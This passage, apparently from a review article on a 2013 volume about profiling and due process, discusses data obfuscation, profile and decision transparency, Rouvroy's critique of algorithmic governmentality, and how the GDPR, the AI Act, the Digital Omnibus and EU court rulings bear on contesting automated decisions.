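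A user who can deny any single query can still be profiled. If six of Vera's searches are about diabetes and the forty invented ones are about forty other subjects, diabetes still stands out. The company can show her adverts for glucose meters without knowing which queries are real. The extension's first release had roughly this weakness. According to *TrackMeNot*, its output resembled random noise, which a search engine could filter out without losing much information about the user. The extension also drew on a fixed list of words, so any query outside the list had to be genuine. The developers responded to these criticisms within a month. In a study described in *Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (2017), researchers later broke TrackMeNot's protection with ordinary machine-learning classifiers and a short history of the user's searches.

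Noise is more effective when it targets the model behind the profile. *HARPO* (2021) mentions an experiment by Degeling and Nierhoff that led the data company BlueKai to assign people the wrong interests. AdNauseam, a later tool from Howe and Nissenbaum, clicks on adverts in the background. *HARPO* criticises it for adding noise without regard to the tracker's model and without hiding that it does so.

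Many people can't add useful noise. Hanna can only raise her water bill, which is already too high. If she gave the benefit office false figures, she would be committing fraud.

Obfuscation also raises moral objections, which Brunton and Nissenbaum address in *Obfuscation: A User's Guide for Privacy and Protest* (2015). Chilson's critical review, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2018), reports that they concede obfuscation is lying but hold that a legitimate aim may justify it. To the objection that it pollutes data which could benefit everyone, they reply that most data sets have no clear social norms about pollution, and that other values may sometimes outweigh the integrity of the data. To the objection that obfuscators free-ride on services funded by other people's data, they reply that the blame belongs to the companies that prey on users, and that people who protect themselves have no duty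 to rescue the rest.

These replies draw on an argument about unequal power and knowledge. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, Brunton and Nissenbaum write that people who know about us have power over us, and that an ordinary city dweller is watched from the moment she leaves her flat. She can't realistically refuse or find out what happens to the data, so she has few other means of defence.

Chilson objects that powerful people use obfuscation too. In 2011, for example, automated accounts flooded the Twitter hashtags of Russian protesters with gibberish and patriotic messages. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight*, Brunton replies that anyone with secret police, strong encryption and money has little need of it. That may explain who depends on obfuscation, but it doesn't make every use of it fair. Chilson makes a better point about free-riding, which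 is that a service that relies on advertising might close if everyone obfuscated. Bystanders can also lose money. Advertisers sometimes pay by the click, so a small shop with no power over anyone may have to pay for AdNauseam's false clicks. The argument from unequal power justifies deceiving the tracker, but it doesn't justify making the shop pay.

Koops sees some promise in obfuscation but thinks it may be a last resort. In *How to Win (at Least) Time in the Information Power Game*, Burkert (2016) similarly concludes that it can give people more time without shifting the balance of power very far.

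### Guessing how one will be read

Hildebrandt's *Profile transparency by design?* (2013) is about what happens before any decision. It builds on "double contingency", a term the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann used for a situation in which two parties each act on what they expect the other to expect.

Suppose Noor has a job interview with Paul. She wears a suit because she thinks he will expect one. He knows that applicants dress up, so he ignores the suit and asks about a project that failed. She guesses that he will distrust a polished answer and tells him frankly what went wrong. He might take this for confidence or carelessness, and she watches his face to find out which. Neither can be sure how the other is reading them, so both keep adjusting, and Noor may go home with a different idea of what she is good at.

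Hildebrandt thinks people form a self and create shared meanings through this kind of guessing. In another essay, on life in smart environments, she quotes the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's remark that communication is "a successful misunderstanding". She also thinks the guessing relies on infrastructure that keeps meanings fairly stable, such as language, writing and print. For example, citizens and judges can argue about the same words because legislators print their laws.

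Now suppose the employer replaces Paul with a program that compares video interviews with recordings of past employees. The employer can anticipate Noor's behaviour from data on thousands of other people, but she doesn't know whether her suit, her vocabulary or the length of her pauses affects the score. Hildebrandt calls this one-sided anticipation "single contingency". Noor can't adjust to the program as she did to Paul, or tell when it has misread her.

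Profile transparency would let Noor anticipate the profiler in turn. Hildebrandt calls for interfaces that give people an intuitive and unobtrusive sense of how others are profiling them, and for technical methods of tracing and contesting the algorithms. Noor might then learn before the interview that long pauses count against her and, if she stammers, ask for a different kind of interview. She would have little protection if this depended on each employer's goodwill, which is a good reason to seek transparency in the digital infrastructure itself, as Hildebrandt does. Hildebrandt calls building such safeguards into technology "legal protection by design".

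Hildebrandt accepts that transparency can never be complete, partly because people can take in only so much. She compares the problem to clair-obscur, the Renaissance technique of painting in contrasts of light and dark. Somebody would have to decide what stays hidden, and an employer would have its own reasons for what it chose. Even well-chosen disclosures have side effects. If applicants train themselves to speak without pauses, the employer will retrain the program, and the people who can afford a coach will adapt fastest.

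Knowing one's profile may not be enough either. Delacroix and Veale (2019) argue in *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self* that ethical agency requires a gap between the self people present and the self they conceal. A program that infers anxiety from Noor's pauses narrows that gap even if she knows exactly how it works.

### Who has to act

| | Obfuscation | Decision transparency | Profile transparency |
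|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The person profiled, usually with a software tool | The organisation that decided, and auditors | Legislators and the engineers of the infrastructure |
| What it hides or reveals | Hides real data among false data | Reveals the data and weights behind a decision | Reveals how a profiler is likely to read someone |
| Where it fails | When others produce the data or can filter the noise | When there is no clear decision, or nobody can explain the model | When people can't absorb the information, or firms withhold it |

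Vera can install TrackMeNot right away, but Noor and the restaurant owner have to wait for someone else to act. The two kinds of transparency also come at different moments, which led Koops and Hildebrandt to disagree about the European Commission's 2012 draft of a new data protection regulation. The draft would have required organisations to tell people beforehand about certain automated decisions and their envisaged effects. Koops reports that Hildebrandt saw this requirement as potentially revolutionary. Koops himself considered it a good addition, but doubted that advance notice would give people much control.

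The remedies can also conflict. Koops is hesitant about revealing the whole risk assessment to applicants, because people with bad intentions could use the knowledge to feed it misleading data. The Dutch state defended the secrecy of SyRI's indicators on similar grounds. Successful obfuscation therefore strengthens an organisation's case for secrecy. Profile transparency is more vulnerable to this argument than decision transparency, because it gives people the information while they can still change their data.

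### Rouvroy's objection

Rouvroy expects little from transparency tools because she thinks operating within algorithmic governmentality disables them. Even if everything became transparent to everybody, people would have no time or place to contest it. Noor could illustrate this. She sees that pauses lower her score and practises until she no longer pauses, but nobody has asked whether pauses have anything to do with the job. Rouvroy thinks resistance has to come from places outside the system, such as courts, theatres and laboratories.

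Koops can answer persuasively that people outside the system need information from inside it. The restaurant owner wants to know about the conviction so that he can raise it in an appeal, the kind of slow, spoken procedure that Rouvroy defends. The judges in the SyRI case had such a forum, but they could not assess the system without access to its model. Hildebrandt can add the example of print. Citizens can quote a printed statute against the state that uses it to govern, and she thinks the rule of law developed around that possibility. Rouvroy herself allows that people could redesign technology to make room for "the common" and protect the new design by law.

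Decision transparency works only where somebody is obliged to hear objections. Koops praises an Amazon page that shows customers which purchases shaped their recommendations and lets them exclude gifts. This improves the recommendations but gives customers no opportunity to question whether Amazon should be profiling them. The restaurant owner is better placed because he can appeal the municipality's decision, and he would need that right however clearly the municipality explained it.

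## How reviewers, scholars and European law took up the ideas

At least two law journals reviewed the book. In the Birkbeck Law Review of April 2014, Devin Frank called the authors' discussions of data mining and machine learning "well articulated, thought-provoking and fascinating". Routledge selected that quotation for its page about the book, so it may leave out any doubts Frank had. Ann Kristin Glenster reviewed the book for the Cambridge Law Journal in 2017.

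### What later authors took from it

The book's influence is hard to trace, because some of its ideas had already appeared elsewhere and later authors may have taken them from those earlier publications. Hildebrandt's own *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019) credits profile transparency to a paper she published in 2012 and does not cite the 2013 volume. Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns were writing about algorithmic governmentality before the book came out, so an author who uses the term need not have read Rouvroy's chapter. The subtitle of *Being Profiled* (2018), a collection that Hildebrandt co-edited, marks ten years of an older book, *Profiling the European Citizen*, although the collection looks like a sequel to the 2013 volume.

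Delacroix and Veale cite Rouvroy's chapter for the idea of "data behaviourism", which they explain as the belief that induction from large amounts of data can anticipate what people will do. Their definition is milder than Rouvroy's because it leaves out her complaint that nobody asks people for their reasons. They apply the idea to programs that detect emotions. One of their examples is an Amazon patent for a voice assistant, which includes a drawing of the assistant offering a chicken soup recipe to a woman who seems ill or upset. They argue that if such a device removed the causes of a parent's anger before the parent felt it, the parent would lose the chance to learn from that anger.

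*Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) cites Hildebrandt for the phrase "Transparency by Design" and van Otterlo for how machine learning changed the search for patterns, presumably referring to their chapters in the volume. The paper turns the phrase into nine principles for organisations that develop automated decision systems. Hildebrandt wanted people like Noor to be able to guess how a program will interpret them, while Felzmann and colleagues mainly offer developers a procedure. But they also insist that information is transparent only if its audience can understand it, which is close to what Koops took from Heald.

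Some of the book's readers work far from law. A performing-arts publication from Helsinki lists both Rouvroy's chapter and the editors' introduction, *Privacy, due process and the computational turn at a glance*, in its references. In March 2026, Tilburg University's entry for Koops's chapter, *On decision transparency, or how to enhance data protection*, showed 25 Scopus citations and 1,383 downloads. The citation count is modest for a thirteen-year-old chapter, though Scopus misses many books.

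The book's contributors have probably done the most to develop its ideas. According to Delacroix and Veale, Hildebrandt's *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) proposes "counter-profiling", or mining data about the behaviour of those who profile others. People could do this together, much as news organisations scrutinise governments. In her 2019 article, Hildebrandt gives the example of the project de Vries worked on, which produced DataBait.

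In the same article, Hildebrandt defends purpose limitation and data minimisation, the principles in which Koops had lost faith. She argues that they make for better machine learning, because a program can learn only after someone has fixed its task, its measure of success and its examples. She quotes a rule from medical informatics that people should use data only for the purpose for which they collected it. Her example is a model that predicted the risk from pneumonia. It was accurate on the records, but it rated patients with asthma, chest pain or recent heart problems as low-risk. Doctors saw at once that this was wrong. Hospitals routinely admit such patients, and the treatment may have kept their death rate down.

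This is a good argument that purpose limitation has not become obsolete. It also supports the narrower version of Rouvroy's premise, that testing a model against the records doesn't test the records themselves. But it doesn't counter Koops's evidence that organisations ignore purpose limitation in practice.

Hildebrandt proposes "agonistic machine learning", which would require organisations to model the same person in different ways and let those affected challenge the choice of model. The bank that could group Cleo with either Ada or Dan would have to compute both groupings, and Cleo could argue about which one made sense. The proposal would require institutions to act on de Vries's lesson that there are many ways to make a machine generalise.

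### Koops's objections and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grew out of the 2012 draft on which Koops and Hildebrandt disagreed. Koops had doubts about advance notice, and he also objected that the draft's rule on automated decisions covered only fully automated ones. The European Union adopted the regulation in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018.

The limit on fully automated decisions remained. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

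European data protection authorities said in 2017 that a decision is still automated under Article 22 if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. So the refusal of the restaurant owner's licence would count as automated if the official merely copied the risk score. It would not if the official seriously weighed the score against other evidence, but the owner has no easy way of finding out which happened.

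It is less clear whether the GDPR met Koops's objection about timing. When organisations collect people's data, or soon afterwards, Articles 13 and 14 require them to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the envisaged consequences. Article 15 uses the same words, but lets people ask at any time, including after a decision. Only Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a full right to explanation or only a limited right to information, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports.

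Article 80 of the GDPR lets people have a non-profit organisation exercise their right to a remedy for them, so that somebody able to understand a scoring system can take up the complaint. Koops took the difficulty of understanding such systems more seriously than most. Hildebrandt hopes that these organisations will challenge the accuracy and relevance of profiles.

### Two judgments about credit scores

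The EU's Court of Justice has since addressed both of Koops's objections. The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) began when a lender turned down an applicant to whom SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given an unfavourable score. The agency told the applicant only in outline how it calculates scores. It argued that it merely helps its customers, who make the decisions. In December 2023 the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation, since the agency would have no duty to explain how it had calculated the score, and the lender, which would have that duty, would not know.

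This weakens the restriction of Article 22 to fully automated decisions but does not remove it. An agency can no longer avoid Article 22 just because a bank employee makes the final decision, but a court still has to establish how strongly the employee relied on the score.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that Article 15 entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information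 to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Much of this resembles decision transparency. The customer learns about her own result once she has something to contest, and an independent body can examine what the company wants to keep secret. The restaurant owner could learn that he would have got his licence if he had paid his tax on time.

The agreement between Koops and the Court suggests that Koops had identified a real defect in the draft, one that judges met again when people asked for explanations. It does not show that Koops influenced the judges. They were interpreting the words of the regulation in cases that national courts had sent them, and by then many other scholars had argued for a similar reading. The Court's judgments also rarely cite academic writing, so they cannot be used to trace any influence.

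Some of his hardest cases remain difficult. The GDPR lets national laws restrict these rights to protect public security, so the authorities who want a "risk-free" zone could still have grounds to withhold the explanation. The woman whose car the police keep stopping is worse off, because a separate directive governs police data and no single decision explains the stops.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

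The EU's 2024 AI Act drops the requirement that a decision be fully automated. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A manager who reads Noor's interview score, thinks it over and rejects her would have to explain both.

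The list of high-risk systems determines who benefits from Article 86. It includes systems for hiring, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on essential public benefits. In insurance it covers only life and health policies, so Article 86 would not help the driver who pays more because she refuels late at night. Hanna's position is uncertain because an inspector's visit may not count as a decision with significant effects.

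The AI Act's timetable has also slipped. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its AI part would delay the requirements for the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Digital Omnibus Update*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave final approval to changes to the AI Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Article 86 depends on the high-risk list, so delaying the rules for those systems may well delay the article's practical effect too.

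The Omnibus would also change Article 22 of the GDPR. At present, a bank that wants to automate loan decisions must show that automation is necessary for the contract, which is hard to do if an employee could decide instead. Under the proposal, the possibility of a human decision would no longer count against the bank. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to replacing a prohibition that has limited exceptions, and calls the existing rule one of the regulation's strongest safeguards. People could still contest the result, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the proposal's lighter duties to inform people would not apply to automated decisions. People would keep most of their means of arguing with a decision but lose some of their power to prevent automation. Koops, who cared mainly about what people can do after a decision, would have less reason to object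 than Rouvroy, who wants people to meet someone who will listen.

These changes to the GDPR were not yet law as of the latest reports. Members of the European Parliament tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data. This is relevant to another of Koops's complaints, because a narrower definition would put even more profiling outside the law. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 22 keeps its 2016 wording.

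### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

Both Koops and the Court of Justice assume that people who understand a decision are better able to challenge it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of what GDPR explanations require, takes the same view, arguing that a person must know how the model works and why it produced this result. Some recent work casts doubt on how much such understanding helps people challenge decisions.

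Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in 19 countries and in fields such as employment, credit and public benefits. Stewart recorded how well the organisation had explained its decision, whether the challengers had access to evidence about the system, and whether they won. Winning included settlements of at least $50,000. A detailed explanation gave specific factors together with weights or thresholds, which is roughly what Koops wanted for the restaurant owner. These are the results for the disputes that had ended:

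| Explanation given | Challengers who won with access to evidence | Challengers who won without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Challengers who received better explanations did not visibly succeed more often, while those with access to evidence succeeded far more often. Stewart acknowledges that this comparison cannot show that access causes success. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong. The coding adds to this problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to manage. One researcher did all the coding, and only 13 disputes in the table lacked access, or 11 according to another of Stewart's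 tables. The study also leaves out people who received a good explanation and settled the matter by phone.

Many organisations explain a decision by describing a small change that would have reversed it, the kind of answer the Court suggested in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) conclude that such explanations are poor at revealing errors in the data or the computation. Suppose the bank tells Gus, who has six years in his job, that he would have got the loan with eight. He now knows that he could apply again in two years, but he has learned nothing that shows the refusal was wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish help with getting a better decision in future, which they call "recourse", from contestability, which they define as having enough information to demand that the organisation revoke the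 decision it made.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to say what would be enough. Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 80%. Gus can object that he would in fact have repaid, or that people with his record repay more than 80% of the time and the model has underestimated his chance. An explanation seldom establishes either. At most it shows that the model makes a mistake about somebody similar to Gus. The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should make a bank reverse its decision by its own standards:

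- Equally good models disagree about the person. Any cut between two and eleven years fitted the bank's six earlier borrowers perfectly, and Gus gets the loan if the cut is at four.
- The organisation has a fact wrong, and correcting it would change the result. The restaurant owner may have paid the tax on time after all.
- The organisation has left out a fact that would overturn the result, such as Hanna's brother staying at her flat.

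Data protection law has always let people correct wrong facts, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the other kinds of evidence. Disagreement between models is the newest ground for contesting a decision and probably the hardest to use. Gus can't discover it from his own file, and a bank that has trained one model has little reason to train others and tell him what they predict. He may also lose the argument if the bank replies that it has to draw the line somewhere.

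Stewart proposes that after an unfavourable decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application to the same model and see how the score changes. A 58-year-old job applicant might find that a later graduation year turns her rejection into an acceptance, and the employer would then have to justify the difference. Huang and Grote independently suggest allowing a limited number of such queries. Koops had imagined auditors probing a system in a similar way, and his worry about misleading data applies here too. Stewart expects the cap to prevent most of this, and would allow tests of fraud detection systems only through licensed representatives. Hanna would then depend on a representative to test the model, though she could still tell them about her brother.
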